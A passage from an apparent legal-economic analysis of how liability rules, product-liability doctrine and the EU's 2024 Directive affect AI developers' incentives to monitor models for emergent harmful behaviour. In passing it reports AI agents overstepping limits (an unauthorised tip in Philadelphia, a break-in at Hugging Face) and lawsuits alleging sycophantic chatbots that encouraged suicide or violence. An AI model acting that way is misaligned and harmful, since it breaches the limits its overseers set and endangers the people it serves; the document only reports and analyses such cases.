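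In their example, five of a company's many employees commit a wrong if the company doesn't monitor them, and the authorities have a one-in-five chance of detecting each wrong. With monitoring, three employees commit a wrong, but the chance of detection rises to one in two because the authorities can obtain the company's own files and recordings. If the fine for each detected wrong is F, the company expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × F = F without monitoring. With monitoring, it expects to pay 3 × 1/2 × F = 1.5F, plus the cost of the monitoring. Raising the fine widens this gap, which makes monitoring even less attractive.

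More generally, suppose the company commits n₀ wrongs if it doesn't monitor and n₁ if it does, and the chance of detecting each wrong is p₀ without monitoring and p₁ with it. If monitoring costs M and the fine for each detected wrong is F, the company monitors only if (n₀p₀ − n₁p₁)F is greater than M. When n₁p₁ is larger than n₀p₀, monitoring increases the total fines the company can expect to pay, so no fine is high enough to make it monitor.

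Even when monitoring reduces the company's fines, it may reduce them by less than the harm it prevents. In another version of the example, monitoring leaves only two wrongs and a one-in-three chance of detecting each, so expected fines fall from F to two-thirds of F. If each wrong does $10m of harm, preventing three is worth $30m to society. A $30m fine makes the company pay, on average, for the remaining harm, but monitoring then cuts its expected fines by only $10m. Cutting them by the full $30m would take a $90m fine. The company would then expect to pay three times the harm for every wrong that still occurred, so it would spend too much on prevention and do too little business.

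A company that owed nothing as long as it monitored properly would have no such worry about its records. But it would ignore the harm its staff still did and take on too much risky business, as Shavell's drivers do under negligence. Arlen and Kraakman would therefore combine the two approaches by setting a high default penalty and reducing it for a company that monitors, investigates and reports what it finds. The reduced penalty equals the harm divided by the chance of detection, so the company still pays for the remaining harm on average. The table applies this to the original example, in which each wrong does $10m of harm.

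| Rule | Fine per detected wrong if the company doesn't monitor | Fine if it does | Expected fines if it doesn't | Expected fines if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fine | $20m | $20m | $20m | $30m |
| Fine only for failing to monitor | $20m | $0 | $20m | $0 |
| High default, reduced for monitoring | $50m | $20m | $50m | $30m |

The actual harm is $50m without monitoring and $30m with it, so only the last rule makes the company's fines equal the harm in both cases. Under that rule, the company will monitor whenever doing so costs less than $20m, which is what the monitoring is worth to society.

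The penalty must also give the company a reason to report a wrong once it has found one. The company pays $20m if it reports, but if it keeps quiet it pays the default penalty of $50m only if the authorities find out for themselves. It will report if it thinks the chance of their finding out is above 40 per cent. If that chance is 25 per cent, the default penalty has to be at least $80m.

The federal sentencing guidelines of 1991 already reduced fines for companies with compliance programmes, but Arlen and Kraakman thought the reductions were badly designed. A company that earned full credit paid at most 40 to 80 per cent of the base fine, and some paid no more than 5 to 20 per cent. The guidelines did not account for the chance that the wrong would go undetected. They also denied credit for monitoring if senior officials had taken part in the misconduct.

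### How far an AI agent resembles an employee

Like a company with a large staff, a developer can't fully control its models, but it can watch them more closely than anyone else. Its records can also help outsiders trace harm to it that they would otherwise never have connected with it. But a court would not necessarily treat a model as an employee. Ramakrishnan thinks holding developers liable for their models' "torts" as if the models were staff would be a very aggressive step, which many courts would be reluctant to take.

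Monitoring employees works largely by frightening them. If staff believe that the company listens to their calls, it gains nothing by actually listening, which would only cost money and produce evidence against it. Employees can work this out, so they may not believe the threat. Arlen and Kraakman regard this as a further reason to penalise companies that fail to monitor. A developer mostly avoids this problem because it monitors a model mainly to find and remove faults, which it can't do by pretending to monitor.

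Removing a fault can also do far more good than dismissing an employee, because retraining changes every copy of the model. In Arlen and Kraakman's example, monitoring makes detection two and a half times as likely, so it lowers the company's fines only if it prevents more than 60 per cent of the wrongs. A developer that understands a fault might well manage that. But if it discovers emergent behaviour that it doesn't know how to remove, monitoring prevents little harm, and the records still help every victim. They may help a great many, because all the copies behave in much the same way. A transcript that shows a fault in one copy is therefore evidence against all of them, whereas a clerk's theft proves little about other clerks.

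A developer's reluctance to monitor should therefore depend on how well it can fix the problems it finds. If detection methods improve but repair methods do not, developers could become less willing to monitor.

### What companies have written down and reported

A well-known recent example of employees avoiding records comes from General Motors. In 2014 it recalled about 2.6 million cars whose ignition switches could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. Anton Valukas, the lawyer GM hired to investigate, reported that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any, though he could not identify a lawyer who had given that instruction. A 2008 company presentation had advised staff to write that a part "does not perform to design"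 instead of calling it defective.

GM's employees evidently worried about how their words would look in court. The case is weaker evidence that such worries stop a company from investigating, because GM had received complaints about the switches for years and opened several inquiries. The lack of notes may have made it harder for the company to connect those complaints and inquiries. An engineer working for a bereaved family's lawyers found that GM had changed the switch without changing its part number.

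Environmental law offers evidence on whether lighter penalties persuade companies to report their own violations. Under a 1995 policy, the EPA generally doesn't seek the part of a fine that reflects how serious a violation was. It also doesn't recommend prosecution. To qualify, a company must find the violation through its own audit, correct it promptly, cooperate, and plan to prevent others.

Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, studied companies that had used the policy. Facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they reported. Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, found that hazardous waste facilities were more likely to report violations if regulators inspected them often, and that those that reported were less likely to be inspected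 afterwards. She warned that some might report to avoid inspections.

These studies measure whether companies report violations, not whether they look for them, and a company can report a violation it had known about all along. They also concern fines and inspections, which a regulator can promise to reduce, but it can't make that promise on behalf of private victims. Still, the studies suggest that leniency works best alongside outside scrutiny, because a developer that expects nobody else to find a problem gains little from a reduced penalty for confessing.

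### The suits against OpenAI

The suit that Adam Raine's parents filed in August 2025 shows how plaintiffs can use a developer's internal disagreements against it. According to Ramakrishnan's account, the complaint alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch of GPT-4o to 13 May 2024 to beat Google's Gemini by a day. It also alleges that he personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming (deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour). If the parents can prove this, they can argue that OpenAI released the model after its own experts had warned against it, which is far more damaging than a missed test.

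First County Bank made a similar allegation about Microsoft in a suit it filed in December 2025. The bank alleges that Microsoft approved the release through a safety board it shared with OpenAI, knowing that testing had been cut short. Joining such a board gives a company a say over dangerous releases, but also knowledge that a plaintiff can use against it.

OpenAI relies on its records too. While the plaintiffs cite the dispute over its tests, its answer to the Raines cites the results, in "the safety scorecard OpenAI publicly releases". A cautious lawyer might conclude that a developer should run the tests, publish the scores and discourage staff from putting their doubts in writing. That would make emergent behaviour harder to discover, because the first sign of it is likely to be somebody's doubt about an odd result.

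*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and that the suits share long passages. Private plaintiffs filed five more complaints around the same time. Three of the new cases, including one over the death of a 15-year-old, are negligence suits that Tech Justice Law (2026) brought in San Francisco.

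Two other disputes concern what OpenAI knew about particular users. A woman has sued the company over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked the court to throw out the case, arguing that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone. That argument is harder to make in the suits over the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, because OpenAI had reportedly already banned the attacker's account.

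A ban shows that a person or program at the company noticed a problem with the user. If the user later harms someone, the victims' lawyers can ask why the company thought the user too dangerous to serve but not dangerous enough to report. A company that never reviewed its users' conversations would not face that question. If courts held developers liable for failing to warn about users they had flagged, but excused those that flagged nobody, developers would have a reason to flag fewer people. This would be the actual-knowledge rule applied to users instead of models. Courts could avoid creating that incentive by also asking whether a reasonable developer would have reviewed the conversations.

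### How far strict liability would help

Under strict liability a plaintiff doesn't have to prove breach, and so doesn't need the developer's records for that purpose. Ramakrishnan considers this at most a partial solution, because evidence that a developer knew of a danger could still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for suffering. Legislatures could abolish such awards, but he thinks compensatory damages alone often produce too little care. The risk of bad publicity would also remain under any liability rule.

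In the running example, a strictly liable developer that monitors expects to pay $12m, of which $2m is for harm that occurs despite the fix. A developer that finds a danger and fixes it shouldn't face punitive damages, but a jury might reason that it knew the model was dangerous and released it anyway. If juries awarded people harmed despite the fix five times their losses, the $2m would become $10m, and monitoring would cost the developer $20m, the same as not monitoring. With smaller awards, monitoring would still be cheaper.

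Small faults could discourage monitoring more than large ones. Suppose monitoring also reveals a minor fault that does $1m of expected harm and would cost $3m to fix. Society is better off leaving it alone. But if a document shows that the developer decided to do so, juries might award victims four times their losses, and the developer would expect to pay $4m. It would therefore spend $3m on the fix, $2m more than the fault would have cost it had it never known. Five such faults would cost it an extra $10m, more than the $8m that monitoring saves. A broad search for unexpected behaviour is likely to find many minor faults.

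Ramakrishnan adds that evidence of causation is more damaging under strict liability, because a plaintiff who has it has little left to prove. Under negligence, the same evidence does less harm to a developer that can show it was careful, but evidence of carelessness does more harm, because the whole case may depend on it. He concludes that each rule discourages investigation more than the other in one respect, and that any liability to compensate victims will discourage it to some extent.

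Which effect is larger probably depends on the harm. When victims can easily identify the model, the developer's records add little to their proof of causation, and the developer has less to fear from those records under strict liability than under negligence. It has more to fear from them under strict liability when only the records could connect the model to the harm, as with Wagner's chemical manufacturers.

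### Protecting a developer that looks

Lawmakers have tried several ways to stop companies' own records from being used against them. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence prevents a plaintiff from using a repair made after an injury to prove negligence or a defect. A court may still admit the repair for other purposes, such as showing that it was feasible if the defendant denies this. Courts have often refused to apply the rule to the investigation that led to the repair, so a developer's analysis of what went wrong can still reach the jury. The rule also doesn't cover repairs made before the injury. If a developer patches its model in March and someone using the old version is hurt in April, the victim can use the patch as evidence.

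A safe harbour goes further and excuses a company for problems it finds itself. Texas's 2025 AI law, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, gives a defence to a company that discovers its violation through testing, including red teaming. But only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, so the defence doesn't protect a company from an injured person's suit. Most of the Act's prohibitions also require intent to cause the harm, and a developer by definition doesn't intend emergent behaviour. Extending the defence to ordinary tort suits would leave victims uncompensated for whatever harm remained. The defence would also have to require a fix, or a developer could escape liability by finding a danger and doing nothing.

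A privilege keeps the company's findings out of court. By the end of 1996 at least 18 states had some form of privilege for environmental audits. In Arlen and Kraakman's example, a perfect privilege would keep the chance of detection at one in five even if the company monitored, so monitoring would cut its expected fines by 40 per cent. But for the company to pay for the harm on average, the fine would have to be $50m per wrong, five times the harm, and many companies couldn't pay that. Arlen and Kraakman cite a finding that more than a third of the organisations convicted of federal crimes between 1984 and 1990 could not afford to compensate for the harm. The privilege also stops the authorities from using the findings against the guilty employees.

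They considered a narrower protection that would let prosecutors use a company's findings against its staff but not against the company, but they doubted that any company would trust prosecutors to ignore what they had learned. For AI, the main objection to a privilege is that it could hide the only evidence that a model was involved. In the case of the Philadelphia tip, that evidence was Anthropic's records.

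Kaplow and Shavell proposed a discount for reporting in a 1994 article. A wrongdoer who reports pays roughly what it would have expected to pay if it kept quiet, so the deterrent stays the same and the authorities save the cost of an investigation. Suppose a developer has found a harm of $100m and thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that victims will trace it. It will report if doing so costs slightly less than $40m. But if the chance would have been only 20 per cent had it never looked, it would have expected to pay only $20m, so a discount large enough to make it report isn't large enough to make it look. In a private suit, a discount would also leave the victims short unless someone else paid the rest.

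In 2020, law professor Alexandra Lahav proposed a "knowledge remedy", under which a court that found a company guilty of misconduct could make it pay for the missing research on its products' risks. Wagner (2022) builds on the idea in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, proposing that companies be made to rigorously investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning. Schachtman Law's *The Knowledge Remedy Proposal* (2020) objects that Lahav assumes the products injured people, which is what the studies are meant to establish. It adds that plaintiffs' lawyers often fund research themselves and that a single study rarely settles causation.

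Schachtman Law suggests that plaintiffs could instead ask a manufacturer, every year if necessary, whether it believes its product causes a particular harm. If the manufacturer said no, it could not later argue that they had sued too late. The knowledge remedy looks more practical for AI than for chemicals, since a court could order tests on a model without waiting years for disease to appear. The remedy's main weakness is that it begins only after a court has found misconduct, so it does little to make a developer look for problems before anyone is hurt.

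Ramakrishnan suggests penalties that would influence a developer's planning much earlier. A developer that lost a tort suit would owe additional damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident. It could also owe more if it had not employed independent experts to investigate risks of that kind. This is close to Arlen and Kraakman's default penalty. In the running example, a strictly liable developer paid $12m if it monitored and $8m if it didn't, because victims could trace only 40 per cent of the harm from an unmonitored model. If a developer that hadn't monitored owed two and a half times the traced harm, it would again pay $20m, so it would choose to monitor.

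To set that multiple, a court would need to know how much harm goes untraced, which is hard to estimate for the same reason the harm is hard to trace. It would also have to decide whether the developer had monitored well enough to avoid the extra damages, which brings back the difficulty of proving breach. Ramakrishnan doubts that any such change could fully offset the disincentive liability creates. Arlen and Kraakman are more hopeful, at least about companies and their staff. They argue that even a poorly specified duty to monitor will produce some monitoring, while strict liability on its own may produce none.

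## How product liability treats what a maker should have found

Lawyers often call product liability strict because the victim doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. But the victim does have to prove that the product was defective, and for most kinds of defect the court considers what the maker knew or could have learned.

### Three kinds of defect

American courts recognise manufacturing, design and warning defects. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its maker's own design, as when one bottle in a million leaves the factory cracked. This liability is outcome-based, because the maker pays for any injury the defect causes, however good its inspections were.

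Language models rarely have manufacturing defects, because every copy of a model is the same. A plaintiff might argue that a model departs from its intended design whenever it breaks the rules of conduct that some developers publish for their models, which would bring much emergent harmful behaviour under strict liability. A court would probably answer that a model's hidden tendencies are not manufacturing defects, because they are in every copy and do not set one item apart from the rest of the line.

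A design defect affects the whole product line, and courts have two tests for it. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Liability under this test also depends on the outcome, so a maker can't escape it by showing that it didn't know of the danger. Adam Raine's parents rely on this test in their suit against OpenAI, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). California courts reserve the test for failures that people can judge from everyday experience. A chatbot encouraging a suicide probably qualifies, but an error in a technical calculation may not.

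Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the dangers of a design against its benefits, and considers whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. A negligence court makes nearly the same calculation. California moves the test back towards strict liability: once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

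A product has a warning defect if its maker failed to warn of a risk that it knew about or reasonably should have known about, so the court is judging the maker's conduct.

| Type of claim | What the court asks | Does the maker's ignorance help it? |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect | Did this item depart from its design? | No |
| Design defect, consumer expectations | Was it less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect? | No |
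| Design defect, risk-utility | Did the design's risks outweigh its benefits? | In most states, if nobody could have discovered the risk |
| Warning defect | Should the maker have warned of this risk? | Only if reasonable inquiry would not have revealed the risk |

A developer's ignorance can therefore help its defence in most of the claims that best fit a model's unexpected behaviour. The main exception is the consumer-expectations test, and Ramakrishnan thinks that even there courts in practice infer negligence from an accident that careful makers seldom cause.

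### What the maker should have known

Courts have made it harder for manufacturers to plead ignorance by raising the standard of what they should know. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an insulation worker had developed fatal lung disease after decades of handling asbestos, and the manufacturers had never tested their products' effects on such workers. The federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge of its product, keep up with scientific discoveries about it, and test it as thoroughly as its dangers warrant.

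Product liability law generally holds a maker to what an expert in its field would know, which amounts to a duty to investigate. If courts applied this standard to AI developers, they would expect every developer to know the findings that government testers, universities and rival companies publish. But much of the evidence about emergent behaviour is in the developer's own records, and there the standard depends on how many of those records an expert would have read.

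Failing to test is also seldom a separate ground for liability. Many American courts treat it only as part of a claim about a defective design or a missing warning, so the victim must still show that a proper test would have exposed the danger. A developer that skipped a method with a 40 per cent chance of finding the fault can therefore avoid liability, as it can in an ordinary negligence suit.

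### Duties that continue after the sale

A maker may learn of a danger only when its product is in use. Many courts follow the American Law Institute's 1998 summary of product liability law. Under section 10, a seller must issue a warning after the sale if a reasonable seller would, which depends on four conditions. The seller must know, or have reason to know, of a substantial risk. The people at risk must be identifiable and probably unaware of the danger. The seller must be able to reach them with a warning they can act on, and the risk must be serious enough to justify the effort of warning them.

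According to the institute's commentary, constant monitoring of products in use is usually too burdensome to require. Most sellers need only respond to information that reaches them, though they may have to investigate if they have good grounds to suspect a serious hidden risk. Makers of prescription drugs and medical devices have a stronger duty to keep testing and monitoring their products after sale.

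A developer that hosts its own model is more like a drug company than a ladder maker. It can record every use, it usually knows who its customers are, and it can change the model for all of them overnight. A court could therefore find that monitoring is no great burden. If courts instead gave developers the ordinary seller's duty, the result would be close to the actual-knowledge rule, because a developer with little reason to suspect a problem would have little duty to investigate.

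German courts require more of manufacturers. In 1986 the Federal Court of Justice considered the death of a man whose Honda motorcycle, fitted with another company's handlebar fairing, had become unstable at high speed. The court held that a manufacturer must watch for dangers from combining its product with other companies' accessories, and may have to warn about them. German lawyers distinguish between passive observation, which is collecting and assessing complaints, and active observation, which is seeking out information about how the product performs. An AI developer with such a duty would have to look at what its model does inside other companies' agent software, where some unexpected behaviour is likely to appear. The duty is part of Germany's fault-based law, so a manufacturer is liable only if it has failed to observe or warn as required.

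### Dangers that science could not yet detect

Sometimes a danger comes to light only after a maker has done everything an expert would have done. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), asbestos companies argued that nobody could have known of the risk to insulation workers when the products were sold. The New Jersey Supreme Court refused to consider this "state-of-the-art" defence, partly because the state of the art depends in part on how much an industry spends on safety research. The court reasoned that companies would do more research if they had to pay for undiscovered hazards. Two years later, it confined that decision to its own circumstances and held that a drug company could escape liability for a missing warning by proving that the necessary information had not been available.

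*Beshada* is a case of hindsight liability, which applies the full-information rule even to dangers that nobody could have discovered at the time. Ben-Shahar asks in the title of his article whether courts should do this. The running example gives one answer for dangers that research could have revealed.

Suppose nobody has yet invented a way to detect the dangerous models. The developer could spend $3m on research with an even chance of producing the $4m test. Without the test, the expected harm to society is $20m. With it, the total cost falls to $12m, a saving of $8m. An even chance of that saving is worth $4m, which is more than the research costs, so the research is worth doing.

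Under hindsight liability, the developer expects to pay $20m without the test. With it, the developer expects to pay $10m for monitoring and any fix, and a fixed model isn't defective. Research has an even chance of saving the developer that $10m difference, so it is worth $5m, and the developer pays the $3m it costs. If the state-of-the-art defence is available, the developer owes nothing while the danger is undetectable. Once a test exists, the danger is detectable and the developer has to spend the $10m. Research would then cost it $8m on average, which is the $3m plus an even chance of another $10m, so it does none.

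| Rule | Expected cost without research | Expected cost with research |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $20m | $19m |
| Hindsight liability | $20m | $18m |
| State-of-the-art defence | $0 | $8m |

The defence discourages research into detection for the same reason the actual-knowledge rule discourages monitoring. A developer that improves detection methods creates a new obligation for itself and its rivals. Outside researchers weaken this effect, because a developer can't stop a university or a government institute from inventing a new test.

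Hindsight liability gives developers less reason to do research if competitors can copy the resulting test, because each developer would prefer that another pay for it. With five developers in the same position, a $6m research project with the same chance of success would be worth $20m to society but only $5m to any one of them, so none would pay for it alone. Where no research could have found the danger, hindsight liability can only raise the cost of releasing models. That discourages developers from releasing too many unpredictable models, which may be useful, but it produces no knowledge.

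### Europe's new Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), written partly with AI in mind, replaces a 1985 product liability law and covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December, which had left products launched that day under neither law. Older models stay under the 1985 law. But the preamble, in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), treats a substantially modified product as a new one, including when the change comes from a software update or an AI system's continued learning. A major update could therefore bring an older model under the new law.

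The Directive classifies software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and its preamble treats AI developers as manufacturers. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A developer can't make a dangerous model legally safe merely by listing everything that might go wrong. A court judging a product must consider the effect of any ability the product has to learn or acquire new features after release.

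According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This comes close to strict liability for emergent harmful behaviour. But a preamble guides courts and does not bind them as a law's articles do. The sentence also concerns products that change after release, so a developer could argue that it does not apply because the model had the harmful tendency all along, unnoticed. The developer would then be admitting that it had sold a defective product.

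A developer remains responsible for its model as long as it controls it, and it keeps control while it can supply updates. Makers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product left their hands. That defence fails if the defect comes from software within the maker's control or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A developer that hosts its model must therefore expect to pay for harm from dangers that appear months after release, which gives it a reason to keep monitoring.

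The most important protection left to developers is a state-of-the-art defence. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, either at release or while it controlled the product. The preamble defines that state of knowledge as the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a developer can't rely on its own ignorance. It also can't rely on what was known at release if the science improved while it still controlled the product.

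The defence does little to protect a developer that skipped a check that would have found the defect. In the running example, the $4m of monitoring reveals every dangerous model, so if the method is generally known, the defect was discoverable and the defence fails. The developer then has the same reason to monitor as under ordinary strict liability. The defence discourages only the development of new detection methods, as in the research example. Member states may keep existing rules that exclude the defence, or introduce new exclusions for particular kinds of product in the public interest.

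A developer that monitors its models mainly loses the secrecy of its findings. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. According to the preamble, this can include documents the defendant must create by compiling or classifying what it holds. A court might therefore order a developer to search its transcripts for similar incidents. If the developer refuses, the court presumes the product is defective.

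The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the defendant has, so a developer that kept no records would have nothing to hand over. This looks like Wagner's immunity for ignorance again. The Directive limits this advantage with other presumptions. A court presumes a defect if the claimant shows that the product did not meet mandatory safety rules or that it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The preamble extends the first presumption to products that lack the logging functions the law requires. If proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, perhaps because the claimant would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

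The developer may rebut any of these presumptions, and good monitoring records would help it do so, whereas a developer that never monitored has little evidence to offer. In the earlier example, where victims could trace only 40 per cent of the harm from an unmonitored model, not monitoring cost a strictly liable developer $8m and monitoring cost it $12m. Monitoring would become cheaper only if the presumptions let victims recover for more than 60 per cent of the harm. That seems possible for injuries to a model's own users, who know what they were using, but less likely for injuries to strangers who don't suspect that AI was involved.

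Developers also have less to fear from fixing faults under the Directive than in the United States. A recall does not by itself create a presumption of defect, and a court can't conclude that an old version was defective merely because the developer supplied a better one. The Directive provides for compensation but not punitive damages, so a memo proving that the developer knew of a danger costs the developer less than it would before an American jury.

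The Directive's larger weakness is that it covers only some types of harm. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data not used professionally. Purely financial loss and breaches of privacy don't count by themselves. Suppose victims can recover only half of the $100m in the running example. A developer then expects to pay $10m if it doesn't monitor and $11m if it does, so it has no financial reason to monitor. National fault-based law, including Germany's duty to observe products, remains in force alongside the Directive and may cover some of the rest. The Directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

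### American courts and chatbots

American courts are still deciding whether a language model is a product. The first major ruling came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by the mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. The company argued that its app was a service and that its output was speech. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the claims to proceed.

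Judge Conway noted that courts generally don't treat ideas, words or images as products. But the mother also complained that the app didn't check users' ages, had no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms, and didn't let users exclude indecent content. The judge held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects like these, rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

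That distinction suits design failures much better than emergent behaviour. If a product has no age check, the developer chose to leave it out. When a model produces cruel text that nobody planned, the complaint is closer to one about words, which the ruling doesn't cover. A plaintiff would have to trace the words to some choice the developer made in building or testing the system.

The ruling also shows how internal research can create liability. The mother said Google's technology underlay the app, and she claimed that Google had aided Character Technologies' wrongdoing. Such a claim requires actual knowledge, so overlooking warning signs isn't enough. Judge Conway found the allegation plausible because, according to the complaint, Google's own employees had studied and reported on the dangers of its model. A company without that research would have had a stronger defense to this claim.

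Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats *Garcia* as confirmation that courts are extending their reasoning about the design of social media platforms to chatbots. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, is more sceptical and suggests that early victories like this one might give plaintiffs false hope. The judge had to assume at that stage that the mother's allegations were true, and because the case later settled, no higher court will review the decision.

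Other courts have disagreed about whether apps and platforms are products. Ramakrishnan cites a Missouri appeals court that treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product in 2025, and a California court that refused to treat social media platforms as products in 2023 but let negligence claims continue. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* points out that the court had earlier declined to extend product liability to the platforms.

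In February 2026 a San Francisco court grouped twelve suits against OpenAI as the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". The National Law Review reports that the plaintiffs accuse the company of releasing ChatGPT without adequately testing its "sycophantic design", meaning its tendency to flatter and agree with users. The title doesn't settle whether ChatGPT is legally a product, because the order only coordinates the cases. A federal ruling in April was also procedural. The judge refused to pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT can't be considered a product in its defence against three suits over the Florida State University shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

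Congress could settle the question by passing the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The bill would class AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### Whether AI should count as a product

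Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, is probably the most prominent advocate of treating AI as a product. In a 2024 article, she uses medical devices as her model because American law subjects them to both federal regulation and liability suits. Because medical software keeps changing after approval, she expects regulators to rely less on checks before sale and more on surveillance afterwards. Lawsuits would reveal information about risks and give makers a reason to reduce them. She argues that plaintiffs can base a product claim on a developer's choices about training data and testing, so courts can still consider how the developer worked.

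Kyle Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (2026) proposes removing the need to prove a defect, but only for physical injuries. Manufacturers and deployers would pay for every such injury that arose from the use of an AI system, under a federal scheme like workers' compensation, with fixed scales of benefits and no suits under state tort law. This liability would apply only where the company is best placed to prevent the harm, customers have little reason to avoid it themselves, and insurers can spread the remaining risk across many separate accidents.

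The condition about customers depends partly on their health insurance. Geistfeld (1997) explains in *Products Liability* that well-informed customers, like those in Shavell's model, add the expected cost of injuries to the price, which rewards a maker for spending on safety. If an insurer pays for every injury and charges the same premium whatever the customer buys, the customer considers only the price, and the maker does best by spending nothing on safety. Geistfeld accepts that this is an extreme case, since few policies cover everything.

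Logue's scheme should encourage monitoring more reliably than a defect rule, because a developer could not argue that its model met expectations or that the danger could not have been discovered. Ending state tort suits for these injuries would presumably also end punitive damages, so developers would have less to fear from their own records. But fixed benefits that fell well below victims' losses would weaken the reason to monitor, as the Directive's exclusions do.

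Logue would not extend the scheme to financial advice, because market losses hit many customers at once and insurers can't spread them. Emergent behaviour could create the same problem even when the harm is physical, since every copy of a model may have the same fault. A medical model that started giving a dangerous answer might give it in thousands of clinics in the same week. By Logue's test, the scheme is poorly suited to such risks, though they are the ones developers most need to look for.

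Ramakrishnan's main objection is that American product liability applies only when someone sells or distributes a product. A developer has distributed nothing if it guards a model's weights badly and a thief steals them, if it gives a model to a careless outside tester, or if it uses a model only within the company. In one of his examples, a developer uses an unreleased model as an online sales agent. The model encourages a stranger's delusions about his brother, and the stranger attacks the brother. Negligence law covers all these cases.

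The gap is serious for monitoring because much of the known misconduct by AI agents, including the Philadelphia tip and the break-in at Hugging Face, has occurred during testing and internal use. A developer that faced only product liability would have no reason under that law to watch such runs. Ramakrishnan accepts that courts could keep negligence alongside product liability. He argues only that product liability can't replace it.

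His other objection is that a jury looking for a design flaw may overlook monitoring. California's jury instruction on design defects directs jurors to the cost and disadvantages of an alternative design. But a developer's mistake may have been skipping a test or assigning too few people to review suspicious use, and neither can be described in terms of an alternative design. Suppose a developer uses a separate model to monitor all its others for misuse, and that model misses a cyberattack. Whether product liability applies could depend on whether the monitoring model counts as part of the product, a technical detail that has no bearing on how careful the developer was.

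Ramakrishnan accepts Sharkey's point that testing choices can support a product claim, but he thinks the product framework distorts their importance. Plaintiffs can usually add a negligence claim, but that may not help. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court held that a jury that had found no defect in a car's design could not also find that the company had designed it negligently. A developer whose model passed the test for design defects might use the same reasoning against a claim about poor monitoring, though a court could reject it because design and monitoring claims differ.

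Rules that courts developed for customers may also protect strangers poorly. After a bomber used fertiliser to destroy a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, a court dismissed a claim against the manufacturer because the victims couldn't show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. Ramakrishnan notes that European law arguably avoids this problem because it refers to what a person is entitled to expect, customer or not.

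European law also fills part of the gap for internal use. Under the Directive, a company that develops a product for its own use is a manufacturer, and a product is put into service when someone first uses it commercially in the Union, even if nobody has sold it. A developer that put an unreleased sales agent to work in Europe could therefore be liable to the brother in Ramakrishnan's example. A developer whose model weights were stolen would still have a defence, since it had neither placed the model on the market nor put it into service. The company whose systems OpenAI's models entered could not claim under the Directive, because it isn't a natural person.

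## What product liability has done to safety

American courts developed modern product liability in the 1960s and 1970s, and suits against manufacturers multiplied over the next two decades. If liability makes companies look harder for dangers, accidents should have become rarer over that period, or companies should have discovered defects sooner. Researchers have mostly studied accidents, because governments count them and companies seldom disclose when they discovered a defect.

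### Accident rates while liability grew

George Priest compared the number of product suits in the 1970s and 1980s with national accident rates and found no sign that the growth in litigation had lowered those rates. But many of the accidents he counted may not have involved products, let alone defective ones. Geistfeld adds that injuries may have risen because people were richer and bought more well-made products, even if defective ones were disappearing.

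Other researchers studied single industries. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) reviewed the main results on small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*. Although Shavell had found theoretical advantages in strict liability, they doubted that product liability had made widely sold products much safer.

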